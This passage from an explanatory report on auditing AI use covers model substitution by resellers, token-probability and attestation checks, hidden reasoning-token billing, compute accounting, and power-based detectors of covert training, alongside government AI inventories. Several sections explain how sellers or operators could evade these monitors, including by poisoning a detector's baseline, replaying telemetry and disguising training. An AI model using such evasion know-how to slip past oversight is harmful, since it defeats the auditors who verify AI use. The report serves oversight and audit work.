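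Across the 24 cases, Zhang and colleagues found no relationship between price and loss of accuracy. One service charged 9% more than OpenAI for GPT-4o-mini, but its answers most resembled those of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. The researchers excluded documented resellers such as Microsoft's Azure, so the failure rate can't be applied to the cloud marketplaces through which most large organizations buy.

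A service can also pass the identity test and still perform much worse than the official one. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed on all three services, but its accuracy on a medical exam was about 37%, compared with 83.82% through Google. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers were using the real model with its reasoning reduced or switched off to save money.

### Checks on token probabilities

Before choosing each token, a model calculates a probability for every token it could choose. These probabilities reveal more about the model than the chosen words do, and some sellers return a few of them with the answer. An auditor can run the same text through a trusted copy of the model named on the bill and compare the probabilities. Cai and colleagues consider this the strongest check possible with software alone, but it requires a copy of the model's weights and a seller that returns the probabilities.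 In March 2025, OpenAI and DeepSeek returned up to 20 per token, while Anthropic and Amazon's Bedrock returned none. The probabilities also vary slightly with hardware and software, so the auditor has to allow for small differences.

Karvonen and colleagues developed a check that needs only the text, if the seller reveals the random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices. In a common way of choosing tokens, the software adds random noise to the model's score for each token and picks the highest total. With the same weights and the same seed, an auditor can recalculate both parts. The check then measures:

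gap = highest total − total of the token that the seller returned

Suppose the auditor's copy gives "tenant" a total of 9.1 and "resident" 9.0, and the seller's answer has "resident". The gap of 0.1 could easily come from rounding, but a gap of 5 could not, and many smaller gaps would also be suspicious. In the experiments, an honest seller and the auditor chose the same token more than 98% of the time. After 300 tokens, the check separated a 4-bit version from the original almost perfectly. Detecting smaller changes took thousands of tokens, and some were hard to detect when the auditor and seller used different hardware.

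Auditors can use this approach on stored text long after the seller produced it. If the customer sets the model to always choose the most likely token, the auditor doesn't need the seed. However, the auditor does need every token that came before the ones being examined, so the approach doesn't work on models whose reasoning is hidden.

Karvonen and colleagues also describe a variant that detects a 4-bit version from two tokens. It requires the seller to store a compressed sample of the model's internal calculations while answering. To fake the sample, the seller would have to run the real model anyway, so substituting the 4-bit version would save nothing. The sample doesn't prove that the model wrote the text, though, since a seller could run any text through the real model afterward.

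In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated developers who gave an auditor the model's response to a different input from the one requested. Access to the model's internal calculations helped the auditor detect this more than extra queries or a larger detection program did. They used 1,500 small classifiers, so the result may not carry over to language models.

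### Hardware attestation

A seller could instead use hardware to verify the model. A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a processor that the machine's operator can't read or change. The chip computes a short code, called a hash, from the software and model weights loaded there and signs it with a key from the chip's manufacturer. The customer compares the hash with the expected one. Changing even one parameter changes the hash, so the check detects quantization as well as substitution of a different model.

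Nvidia offers this feature on its recent AI chips. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model with and without it to measure the slowdown. With 64 requests at a time, the protected version produced 943 tokens per second instead of 971, about 3% fewer. With one request at a time it produced about 15% fewer, but commercial services normally handle many at once.

Cost is therefore a smaller obstacle than cooperation. The seller has to install the system, and someone has to publish the correct hash. Only the developer can do that for a closed model, so attestation could prove that a reseller runs the same file as Anthropic, but not what the file contains. The customer also has to check that the signed statement comes from the machine answering its requests and not from a different one. With attestation, the customer has to trust the chip maker instead of the seller. Ansari warns that a capable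 seller might subvert it, and judges that no method of monitoring or verifying AI use is adequate against a seller with the resources of a state.

Cryptographic proofs would remove the need to trust the chip, but they are far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needed 803 seconds to prove each step of a 13-billion-parameter model, plus 986 seconds of preparation. At that rate, a 2,000-token answer would take about 41 days.

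### Reasoning tokens that customers pay for but cannot see

Even when the bill names the right model, the token count may be wrong. Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Sellers charge for these reasoning tokens but often show the customer only a summary, partly because competitors could use the full text to copy the model. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that, among OpenAI's models of the time, o3 used about 25 reasoning tokens for every token of the answer and o3-mini about 46. At o3's rate, a 200-token answer comes with about 5,070 reasoning tokens. At the paper's listed price of $40 per million tokens, the customer pays about 21 cents, including less than one cent for text they can read.

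A dishonest seller could report too many tokens. It could also make the model produce more of them, for instance with a hidden instruction to think in as many steps as possible. The count would then be accurate, but the customer would pay for tokens it didn't need. If a service uses several models together, the seller could add unnecessary calls between them. Sun and colleagues describe these practices as risks but don't show that any seller has used them.

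One proposed check is to predict how many tokens a question should need. Sun and colleagues trained small neural networks to do this for DeepSeek-R1, a model whose reasoning is visible. Fewer than 30% of their predictions were within 25% of the true length. The amount of reasoning can also vary widely when the same question is asked again, so an unexpected count on one request is very weak evidence.

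Other proposals need the seller's help. A seller could publish a hash of the hidden text with each answer. An auditor with permission to see some of the text could later count the tokens and confirm that the seller hadn't changed it. Anthropic took a step in this direction with Claude Opus 4, which returned its full reasoning to the customer in encrypted form. Such audits would catch invented tokens, but somebody would still have to judge whether the real ones were useful.

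*Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) addresses sellers applying less reasoning effort than the customer paid for. Its method does not need a reference model, so it would suit closed models, for which an independent reference is hardest to get.

### What a buyer or a later auditor can still test

Zhang and colleagues recommend that buyers mix a few fingerprint questions into their normal traffic every day or every few thousand requests, because resellers can change models without notice. They also advise keeping the raw answers, the service's address, the response times and the token counts. For open-weight models, it makes sense to keep the random seeds too. The buyer should send the questions from its ordinary account, so that the seller is less likely to recognize a test.

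An auditor who arrives a year later can't use new queries to find out which model answered the original ones, so the possible tests depend on what the buyer or seller kept.

| Records from the period | What the auditor can test | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, answers and seeds for an open-weight model | Whether the named model would have produced the text | Requires all the tokens, including any reasoning |
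| Prompts and answers only | Whether the style or probabilities fit the named model | Compressed versions are hard to tell apart |
| Response times and token counts | Whether they vary more than on the official service | Many innocent causes |
| The reseller's own purchases | Whether it bought enough of the named model | Doesn't show which customer received it |
| Bills and usage records only | Whether quantities, prices and labels agree | A false label can pass |

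Stored answers are better for detecting a switch to a different model than for detecting a compressed version of the same one. Cai and colleagues cite earlier work in which a trained classifier identified which of several unrelated models wrote a text with about 98% accuracy. When they used the same approach to tell original models from their 8-bit versions, it did no better than guessing. An auditor who has the weights but not the random seed can instead calculate how likely the model was to produce the stored words. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that detecting changes such as quantization without the seed takes five to ten times as much text, and a seller can defeat this check by adjusting how randomly the model chooses its words.

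If the texts are gone, the best evidence is probably the seller's invoices from its own supplier. Suppose a reseller billed its customers for two billion Birch tokens in March, but its invoices from Birch's developer cover only 500 million. Unless it had another supplier of Birch tokens, something else must have produced most of the answers. This comparison uses ordinary business records and doesn't depend on the model's behavior, but the auditor needs access to the reseller's books. It doesn't work for a seller that runs an open-weight model on its own machines, because that seller buys no tokens.

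## What do compute records show when no model is billed?

An organization that runs an open-weight model on its own or rented chips pays for hardware, electricity or hours of rental. The rental price is the same whichever model it runs, so the bills don't show which one it used. This matters for rules that depend on which model an organization uses, such as the proposed US bans on Chinese models.

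### The records that remain

Suppose the city that runs the housing office downloads Cedar, an invented open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, and rents 64 AI chips for 30 days so that all its departments can use it. Cedar doesn't appear on any invoice, but the city's activity still leaves several kinds of record.

| Record | Who usually holds it | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
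| Chip or server purchase | Buyer, server builder, distributor | Number and type of chips | Whether anyone switched them on |
| Rental bill | Cloud company | Accelerator-hours | Whether the chips were busy |
| Allocation log | Cloud company or the city's IT staff | Which job had which chips, and when | What the job was |
| Utilization counters | Whoever runs the machines | How hard the chips worked | Which program they ran |
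| Power readings | Data-center operator, electricity supplier | Level and rhythm of activity | Which program used the power |
| Download and network records | Cloud company, the site offering the model | Time and size of a transfer, perhaps the file's name | Whether anyone ran the file |
| Stored model files | The city | The exact model | Whether anyone ran it |

Download records can at best suggest which model an organization used. Cedar's files take up about 140 gigabytes when each parameter is stored in 16 bits. A transfer of that size just before the rental began would be consistent with the city's account, but it could also be old video footage.

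The stored files are the only records in the table that can identify the model with certainty. Cedar's weights are public, so an auditor can compare the hash of the published files with the hash of the city's copy. A compressed or further trained copy won't match, even though it is still mostly Cedar. The city also controls the disk and can delete a file before the auditor arrives.

If the city rents its chips, the cloud company holds most of the other records. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) judged in *Governing Through the Cloud* that customers would find it very difficult or impossible to alter the data behind a rental bill, such as the hardware they requested and the hours they used it. A city that owned its chips would hold nearly all these records itself. The main exceptions are records of the chip sale and the electricity supply.

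Even chip sales can be hard to trace. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how Nvidia's chips reach customers directly, through server builders, or through distributors who sell to many small resellers. US export filings record the total shipped over time, not which chips are in a building today. The US export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, requires inventory logs from one class of approved foreign data centers, but its general record-keeping rules don't cover such logs.

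Electricity meter readings offer a rough check on claims about how heavily chips were used. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites tests in which a server with Nvidia H100 chips drew at most 8.4 kilowatts, 18% below its rated 10.2. At that peak, eight such servers, holding 64 chips in total, would use about 48,000 kilowatt-hours in 30 days. A much lower reading would contradict a claim that all 64 chips ran hard all month. A reading of 48,000 would not confirm the claim, because other equipment in the building could have used the power.

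### Cloud companies as intermediaries

Heim and colleagues developed the idea of using cloud companies' records to oversee AI. They compared cloud companies with banks and airlines, which already keep customer records, check identities and refuse service on behalf of governments. In their proposal, cloud companies would do the same with the largest AI developers and help protect models from theft. Governments could then check developers' reports against the cloud companies' records.

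The proposal dealt with chips and left out services that sell access to a ready-made model, so it covers roughly what token invoices miss. However, it targeted frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, and the researchers wanted to ignore the great majority of customers.

Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial cloud companies between October 2023 and February 2024 and read the privacy policies of several. They found that companies already collect data on billing, power consumption and network traffic, and that some also collect readings from inside each machine, but that companies do not normally inspect customers' code or data. The researchers concluded that a cloud company could estimate how much computing a customer did and probably recognize large training runs, but could not verify which model the customer ran without looking at confidential code or data.

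They call the first task compute accounting and describe two ways to do it. A theoretical estimate starts from the chips allotted to the customer and assumes how heavily they were used. An empirical estimate uses measurements, such as on-chip counts of executed instructions. Either way, the customer's total is an upper limit for any single job, because the customer may have run several.

### The compute provisioning audit

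Avellar and Grunewald turned compute accounting into an audit procedure for export controls. They imagine that the United States lets a foreign cloud company buy advanced chips on condition that it sells no more than a set amount of computation to certain customers. A compute provisioning audit would check whether the company kept to the limit. It has four steps:

1. The cloud company gathers its allocation logs and its billing or usage records for the period and links them to each customer's identifier. If it has readings of utilization or power, it adds them.
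2. It calculates the computation for each customer with the formula below. If it can't measure utilization, it can take the accelerator-hours on the bill and assume a standard utilization, or estimate the computation from power consumption.
3. It adds up all the customer's jobs and checks the total against the accelerator-hours it billed.
4. Twice a year, it reports each customer's total to BIS or to an accredited auditor, with the supporting records.

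FLOP = peak FLOP per second × utilization × active seconds × number of accelerators

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. Utilization is the fraction of a chip's theoretical top speed that it reached, not the fraction of time it was busy, so a chip that runs constantly may still have a utilization of 40%.

Avellar and Grunewald rate the audit as novel because nobody uses such a procedure in export control or other verification systems. They rate its effectiveness as medium because it would give meaningful assurance, but a sophisticated customer could get around it, for example by splitting work across several cloud companies. They call it relatively invasive because it needs limited access to a company's systems, though not continuing access to its customers' proprietary data. They suggest limiting the intrusion by auditing only heavy users in places with a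 high risk of prohibited use. These ratings are their own judgment, and they have not tested the procedure.

The cloud company performs all four steps, so the procedure is closer to a self-report with supporting records than to an independent audit. The check in the third step compares two sets of the company's records. It would catch a job left out of the total by mistake, but a company that wanted to hide a customer could remove the customer from both sets. To detect this, BIS would need to inspect the data center or obtain the customer's copy of the bill. The accredited auditors don't exist yet, because BIS has no accreditation system for them.

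### From chips to tokens

The city's 64 chips each have a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Thirty days have 2,592,000 seconds. At 40% utilization:

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 × 64 ≈ 6.6 × 10²² FLOP

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. The city's computing for the month comes to about 0.7% of that threshold. Its 64 chips would need more than 12 years to reach it, while about 9,600 chips could do so in 30 days.

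By a common rule of thumb, a model needs about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token it processes. Cedar therefore needs about 140 billion FLOP per token, and the city's chips could have processed about 470 billion tokens. If the city had used a model with 7 billion parameters instead, the same record would be consistent with about 4.7 trillion tokens.

The city's 6.6 × 10²² FLOP would also fit a training run. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) note in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that the backward pass, which computes how to adjust a model, takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, which produces its output. The forward pass takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, so training needs about 6. The city could therefore have trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 1.6 trillion tokens.

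The calculation is more useful with a token count. Suppose the city's own software logged two trillion tokens that month. Dividing the computation by twice the number of tokens gives about 17 billion parameters, so Cedar, with 70 billion, could not have processed them all. Even at 100% utilization, the limit would be only about 41 billion. The token count has to exclude cached text, which the chips don't process again in full. This test can rule out models that are too large but never smaller ones, because some of the chips' time may have been wasted or spent on other work. It also counts only the parameters that the model uses for each token. Some large models, called mixture-of-experts models, use a small part of their parameters for each token and need no more computation than a much smaller ordinary model.

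The first two terms of the formula are less certain than the others. A chip's peak speed depends on how precisely it stores numbers. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) lists Nvidia figures for the A100 chip that range from 19.5 trillion operations per second with 32-bit numbers to 624 trillion with 8-bit integers, a 32-fold difference. The customer's software determines which format the chip uses, and the rental bill doesn't show it. Utilization is also uncertain. If the auditor assumes 40% and the true figure is 10%, the result is four times too high. Power readings can narrow the range only after calibration for the particular chip, because power does not rise in proportion to the work done.

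The number of chips and how long they were used are easier to establish than the FLOP performed. The bill in this example should show 46,080 accelerator-hours, which an auditor can compare with the allocation log without assuming anything about the software. An audit report should therefore give the accelerator-hours first, then the FLOP estimate and its assumptions.

Ordinary use of AI takes very little compute on this scale. The housing office used 300 million tokens in March. If Cedar had processed them, one of the 64 chips could have done the work in about 29 hours. An audit limited to heavy users would never look at an office like this, although how the office handles its tenants' applications may matter a great deal to them.

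### What governments have adopted

Government rules have addressed the part of the proposal on customers' identities and very large training runs. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. It also told the Commerce Department to make cloud companies identify foreign customers and report those who trained such models, and the department proposed rules in early 2024. Heim and colleagues used the order as their case study and argued for extending the checks to domestic developers. The new administration rescinded the order in January 2025. The EU's lower threshold remains in force, but it too applies to training. Ansari found no obligation in the EU, US or UK regimes based on inference (running a finished model).

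When Avellar and Grunewald wrote in the summer of 2026, US export controls did not directly regulate renting chips over the internet. A BIS (2026) rule changed that in November. It is intended to stop companies from avoiding restrictions on chip sales by using data centers in third countries. Advanced chips now need a license if a data center uses them to provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives November 19 as the effective date. Overseas data centers that serve such companies must also identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

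To apply this rule, a data center has to know who its customers are and roughly how much computing each one receives. The rule should therefore encourage better allocation records and some form of compute accounting, but it gives the data center little reason to find out which model a customer runs.

The Remote Access Security Act, which Representative Michael Lawler introduced in 2025, would give BIS explicit power to regulate remote access to advanced chips when that access creates risks to national security or foreign policy. ABC News reported in mid-November 2026 that the bill had passed the House. A Senate version exists, but the bill is not yet law. A separate proposal, the Cloud Security Act of June 2026, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department (*US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act*, 2026).

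### Can the records separate training from inference?

If the city says it only runs Cedar, an auditor may want to know whether it has also been training a model. Training loads a chip differently from inference because the chip must work out how the parameters should change and then change them, as well as produce an output. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) found that the last of these steps, the optimizer update, was the easiest to recognize. It probably depends more on the speed of the chip's memory than on its arithmetic, and it shows up as a short, deep dip in power.

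Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current for five seconds at a time. Their recordings covered 17 open-weight models and 25 non-AI tasks. Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that Nvidia's chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. They ran 162 different tasks on nine types of chip.

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a power meter on a whole data center. When many chips train one model together, they calculate and then exchange results about once a second, so the facility's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Inference has no such rhythm because requests of different lengths keep joining and leaving. The rhythm of a real training run drifts, so the researchers used a method from sonar for tracking a signal that drifts.

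Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, took an approach closer to auditing. He recorded one chip's current while it did only the work its operator had declared, then trained a detector on those recordings to flag anything different, so the detector needs no examples of forbidden work.

| Study | Undisguised work | Hardest disguise tested |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.2% of classifications correct, 3.06% false positives | 43% detected |
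| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% of classifications correct | 48–88% detected, at least 98% with an added rule |
| Kimpson and colleagues | At least 96% of training runs detected, 1% false alarms | At least 87% of runs detected over a day |
| Kimpson | One false alarm in 8.8 hours | At least 99.9% of five-second samples flagged |

The hardest disguise to detect in the first two studies was mixing inference with training updates that change only a few parameters. In the simulated data center, it was extreme variation in the amount of work per cycle.

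Because training is rare in most places, a larger share of flags would be wrong in an audit than the accuracy figures suggest. Suppose a cloud company checks 1,000 jobs, of which 10 are training. At Rahman and Tajdari's error rates, their detector would flag all or nearly all of the 10, but also about 30 of the other 990, so about three-quarters of the flagged jobs would not be training. Heim and colleagues warned that even a 5% error rate might be too high if each flag leads to a report to a regulator. Similarly, if each of the city's 64 chips produced one false alarm every 8.8 hours, there would be about 175 a day, though a single observed alarm is too little to estimate a rate reliably. These methods seem better suited to choosing which records to examine than to proving a violation.

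The tests are also narrow. Kimpson used one chip and one small model design with 168 million parameters, while Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data center. Their meter detects a regular cycle, so any other load with a similar cycle can set it off. Rahman and Tajdari's detector was usually more than 90% accurate when trained on one type of data-center chip and tested on another, but often less than 50% accurate when trained on consumer chips and tested on data-center ones.

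Whether an auditor can trust the readings depends on who runs the machines. A cloud company can read the counters on chips it rents out, without relying on the customer. If the city owned the chips, its own software would report the readings, and Gargiulo and Kulp point out that this software could replay old readings from permitted work. Their external probe avoids this problem, but someone has to attach and guard it.

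Kimpson's detector depends on the operator being honest during the first recording. If the operator secretly trains a model while the auditor records the declared work, the detector learns to treat training as normal. Adding 18 samples of training to the 340 that set the alarm level was enough to hide one disguised run completely, with no alarm to warn the auditor. Accidental gaps are easier to notice. When the recording left out idle time, the detector's alarm was on for 99.97% of the chip's idle time.

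A customer who disguises training on rented chips will need more accelerator-hours, which will appear on the bill. In Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, disguises slowed training by 28–69%. The strongest disguise in the data-center simulation did not slow training, but in small experiments it required 93–267% more computation to train a model equally well.

### Can they separate one model from another?

Identifying models without billing records is much harder, and researchers have studied it less. Heim and colleagues cite a detector that was 95% accurate at telling apart ten model architectures, or basic network designs. They doubted it would do as well in practice, because researchers mostly test such detectors on jobs they run themselves, on few kinds of hardware. Rahman and Tajdari cite another system, WAVE, that sorted inference work into families with 87–93% accuracy. It needs such detailed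 measurements that a task takes 13 to 54 times as long. An auditor might accept that delay for a short test, but it would be too slow for an organization's daily work.

Sensors close to a chip can reveal more. Gargiulo and Kulp mention attacks that recovered a network's architecture, and even its weights, from physical signals. An auditor using these methods would need physical access to the organization's machines and would be extracting its property.

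Knowing the architecture still does not identify the model, because two models with the same architecture but different training perform almost the same sequence of operations on different numbers. Cursor's Composer 2 and the Kimi K2.5 model it came from would presumably produce very similar power readings, as would Cedar and a copy that the city had trained further on its own letters. Gargiulo and Kulp's training detector also suggests that models are hard to tell apart this way, since it worked on models that were new to it by relying on features that different models share.

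Memory readings roughly indicate a model's size. A 70-billion-parameter model stored at 16 bits per parameter doesn't fit on one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, so a city with a single such chip couldn't run Cedar at that precision. A 4-bit version needs about 35 gigabytes and would fit. A high reading is weaker evidence of size, because software can reserve more memory than the model needs.

Hardware attestation would suit open-weight models, because an auditor can get the expected hash from the published files without the developer's cooperation. Heim and colleagues suggested that customers could use it to prove facts about their work without revealing their code or data, but in 2024 they considered such uses unproven outside research. A signed statement covers only the chips that produce it. If the city had eight more chips in another building, the auditor would have to find out about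 them from a purchase order, a rental bill or the electricity meter.

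## Do governments' lists of their AI match what they buy?

An auditor usually needs permission to see a company's purchase orders, but governments publish many of theirs. Some governments also publish AI inventories, so a journalist or researcher can compare what an agency says it uses with what it has bought. Such comparisons have revealed AI purchases missing from an inventory. They help less when an agency lists a tool but understates what its staff do with it.

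### New York's first inventory

New York law requires the state's Office of Information Technology Services to publish an inventory of state agencies' AI systems every December 30. The office released the first one in 2025, after agencies spent months reporting their own systems. According to New York Focus' *New York Is struggling to track its own AI use*, only 13 of the state's roughly 100 agencies reported any AI, listing 19 programs in total. These range from Google Translate, which the Department of State uses on forms, to companion robots that the Office for the Aging provides to lonely older people.

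New York Focus then looked for programs missing from the list. State contract records show that both the State Police and the state's homeland security department bought Dataminr, an AI service that monitors for threats. The inventory lists the homeland security department's use of it but has no entries at all from the State Police. The contract alone shows only a purchase, but a police spokesperson confirmed in an email to the reporters that the force uses Dataminr "for notifications only, not for criminal investigations".

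Other gaps came to light because agencies had publicized their AI elsewhere. The Department of Motor Vehicles listed two AI tools but not the facial recognition it has used to detect fraud since 2010. The Office of Children and Family Services listed nothing, although it had publicized a subcontractor's use of AI software to monitor and train caseworkers. At least seven county social services departments use chatbots that the inventory omits. One of them, Onondaga County, said it had not taken part in the 2025 round but would join the next.

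The state has given several explanations. Dru Rai, the director of ITS, told a budget hearing in February 2026 that the list was probably "smaller than it should be", and guessed that agencies had withheld some entries for safety or privacy. According to a note published with the inventory, it leaves out back-office and purely internal tools, and according to a disclaimer, ITS has not independently validated the entries. The state's criminal justice agency, also absent from the list, said ITS had determined that the agency used no products meeting the state's definition of AI.

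The law allows large gaps in the inventory. According to the New York State Senate's *Artificial intelligence (AI) inventory* page, it covers only systems that may "directly impact the public" by controlling, materially affecting or meaningfully influencing activities that bear on the public's safety, welfare or rights. Examples include assessments of individuals by law enforcement, eligibility for benefits and the functioning of emergency services. Basic calculations and simple if-then automation don't count as AI. ITS may also withhold information to protect the security of the state's computer systems, or on grounds allowed by the freedom-of-information law.

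The missing police entry could therefore be a mistake, or the force may have decided that a service that only sends alerts doesn't influence decisions about individuals. The homeland security department may have reported the same product because the law names emergency services. It's also possible that the police submitted an entry and ITS withheld it. Neither ITS nor the police would say whether the force had submitted anything, and nobody has disclosed how many entries ITS withheld. Contract records can show that an entry is missing, but they can't show whether leaving it out broke the rules.

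In an April 2025 audit, the state comptroller described agencies' training in identifying AI as "non-existent" and predicted that the coming inventory would miss some uses. The comptroller also criticized ITS in that audit for having no inventory, Government Technology reported. The comptroller first found New York City's oversight of AI "incomplete and ad hoc" in 2023, and the city still had no complete inventory three years later, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

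ITS says it has since given agencies more documentation and training. It also revised its policy in June 2026, but has not clarified whether bodies such as the Metropolitan Transportation Authority have to report. The next inventory is due on December 30, 2026.

Even a complete list of a government's AI systems might not identify any models. The catalog entry for New York State's list, *NYS AI Systems Inventory* (NY Open Data, 2025), mentions fields for the agency, vendor, product, main AI capability and purpose, but none for the model. A reader can learn that the homeland security department uses Dataminr, but would have to ask Dataminr which models it runs.

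### The US federal inventory

The federal inventory is much larger. For 2025, 56 agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*. The Department of Health and Human Services reported the most, with 447. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies don't have to report, and other agencies can leave out their national security uses.

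The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that runs the inventory, counts "use cases", meaning particular purposes for which an agency develops, buys or uses AI. An agency might report one Copilot subscription under five purposes, or use three contracts for one purpose. The inventory and the contract database could therefore both be complete and still contain different numbers of items.

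Agencies also name the providers of the AI software they use. Government Executive found 102 uses that run on some version of Microsoft's Copilot and 25 mentions of Claude, most of them from the State Department and Health and Human Services. These are counts of product names, not models. The count for Claude may be too low because Microsoft 365 Copilot includes Claude, so some of the 102 Copilot entries may involve it too. The entries can also go out of date quickly. The Trump administration has since ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's software.

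Published totals for 2024 differ because OMB's consolidated list gained entries from more agencies after its release. The version released in December 2024 contained 1,757 uses, and an updated version contained 2,133 by late January 2025. Government Executive compares the 3,611 uses with the earlier total and calculates growth of 105%. Growth from the later total is 69%. Both percentages may partly reflect better reporting by agencies, not only growth in AI use.

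The entries in early inventories had many errors. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) examined reports for fiscal year 2022, when 20 of 23 civilian agencies listed about 1,200 current and planned uses, only about 200 of which were in use. Five agencies gave comprehensive information about every use, while the other 15 had incomplete or inaccurate data. For example, some did not state whether a project was planned or running, and two included uses that they later decided were not AI. GAO compared the entries with OMB's instructions, which is a good way to find blank fields but would seldom reveal a system that an agency had left out.

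### Missing entries and misclassified ones

The Small Business Administration (SBA) adopted a machine-learning tool in 2021 to prevent fraud in pandemic loan programs, but its officials believed they had no AI to report for 2021 through 2023. They told auditors for GAO's May 2026 report, *AI in Small Business Contracting*, that they had looked for AI only within the office of the chief information officer. In 2024, the agency compiled an internal list of 21 uses and announced on its website that it would publish an inventory, but it never published one for that year. Officials couldn't explain why, because nobody had documented the decisions and the staff responsible had left. The agency posted its first inventory, which listed seven uses for 2025, in March 2026 (SBA, 2026).

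In an advisory released in September 2026, SBA's inspector general, its internal watchdog, identified another omission from the inventory, a pilot program for detecting fraud in pandemic loans. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the inspector general also considered the pilot "high-impact". OMB uses this term for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect things such as people's rights, safety or access to government services, and it requires extra safeguards for such uses. SBA managers maintained that the pilot did not qualify, even though its model might flag loans as fraudulent.

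At the Department of Veterans Affairs, the only problem was how the department classified its tools. VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) examined two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, which staff may use with patient information. The department had not classed either as high-impact, and its AI leaders compared them to search engines. The inspectors studied 135 prompts that employees had shared through an internal app and judged 79 of them clinical. Of these, 56 were for writing clinical notes, 17 for summarizing information and six for other purposes. The department had classed Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to appointments and drafts notes, as high-impact. Staff were using the chat tools for similar work without the safeguards that applied to the scribe.

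Employees chose which prompts to share, so the 79 clinical prompts don't show that 59% of all use was clinical. The inspector general found that the department had no way to measure how widely staff used the tools for clinical work. The department also doesn't label medical records written with AI. The inspectors searched its patient-safety reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI. Billing records would not have shown how much use was clinical, because they don't show whether a request concerned a patient.

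The Department of Agriculture's inspector general could not determine whether the department's list of its AI was complete. The 2024 inventory had 82 operating uses and relied solely on an annual request for staff to report their own AI, according to USDA OIG's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026). The department's database of security approvals was little help in checking the inventory, because 73 of the 82 uses had gone into operation without the required approval and were not in the database. The department had still complied with the rule to publish an inventory every year.

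The department has agreed to add an AI checklist to all its IT purchases. The checklist will include confirmation that staff have entered the AI use in the inventory, and the chief AI officer or a delegate will approve or reject each submission. If this works, the inventory will draw on purchasing records as well as self-reports. The checklist would still miss free tools and AI features that vendors add to software the department already has.

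| Case | Problem with the inventory | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| New York State Police, Dataminr | Missing, for unknown reasons | State contract records |
| SBA, 2021 fraud tool | Missing | GAO audit |
| SBA, fraud pilot | Missing, and its classification is in dispute | Inspector general |
| Veterans Affairs, chat tools | Not classed as high-impact | Staff prompts |
| Agriculture, 82 uses | Nobody can verify the list | Inspector general |

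Classification may be a wider problem. In *Disclosure for thee but not for me*, Timm, a lawyer who represents government contractors, reviewed civilian agencies' inventories and found more than 50 uses of AI in procurement or administration, only one of which was labeled high-impact. Timm argues that any tool that helps to evaluate bids clearly belongs in that category. The entries don't support so broad a claim, because OMB's definition covers AI that is a principal basis for a decision, and federal rules require human evaluators to make and document their own judgments. An evaluator who follows those rules could use AI to check a bid's formatting without making it a principal basis for the decision. Finding out whether evaluators rely on the AI would require comparing its output with the final evaluations.

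### From an inventory entry to a contract

USAspending, the federal government's public database of spending, lets a researcher look for the purchase behind a reported use of AI. OMB's questions for the 2024 inventory asked for the contract's identification number, which makes the search easy if the agency supplied it. Without the number, a researcher has to work from other details:

1. Note the agency, vendor, product, purpose and dates in the inventory entry.
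2. Search the spending database for the vendor, including any parent company or reseller.
3. Filter the results by the agency that provided the money, because another agency may have signed the contract.
4. Compare the contract's description, dates and value with the inventory entry.
5. Look for a further source, such as a press release or audit, that connects the product to the purpose.

SBA's fraud pilot, for example, has no inventory entry, so a researcher would start from the inspector general's description of it. The most likely matching purchase is a $300,000 order for Palantir software, described as "SBA Fraud Prevention Pilot and Bootcamp" on HigherGov (2026), a commercial site that republishes federal contract data. A search for contracts that mention AI would miss the order because its description doesn't. A search for contracts signed by SBA would also miss it, because the order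 number, 47QACA26F0050, begins with the code of a purchasing office at the General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of other agencies.

In July, SBA (2026) said it was formalizing the "Fraud Prevention Pilot Program" that it had launched earlier in the year with Palantir software. The name, agency and period all fit the Palantir order, and Bracken also discusses the order alongside the inspector general's finding. This is probably the right contract, although the inspector general may have meant a different pilot. Even a certain match would identify Palantir's software but not the model inside it.

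The inventory covered 2025, but the order ran from January 5 to April 4, 2026. If the pilot started with the order, SBA may not have had to list it yet. OMB requires agencies to report pilots, so the inventory for 2026 will be a fairer test.

A contract can also give auditors reason to question an agency's other statements. In April 2026, SBA officials told GAO that a pause on all AI use, in force since March 2025, was still in effect. They explained that the seven uses in the inventory were at an early stage and did not yet involve end users. An auditor who had the Palantir order could ask whether the fraud pilot was also at an early stage and without end users, but couldn't determine this from the order alone.

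### Where the link breaks

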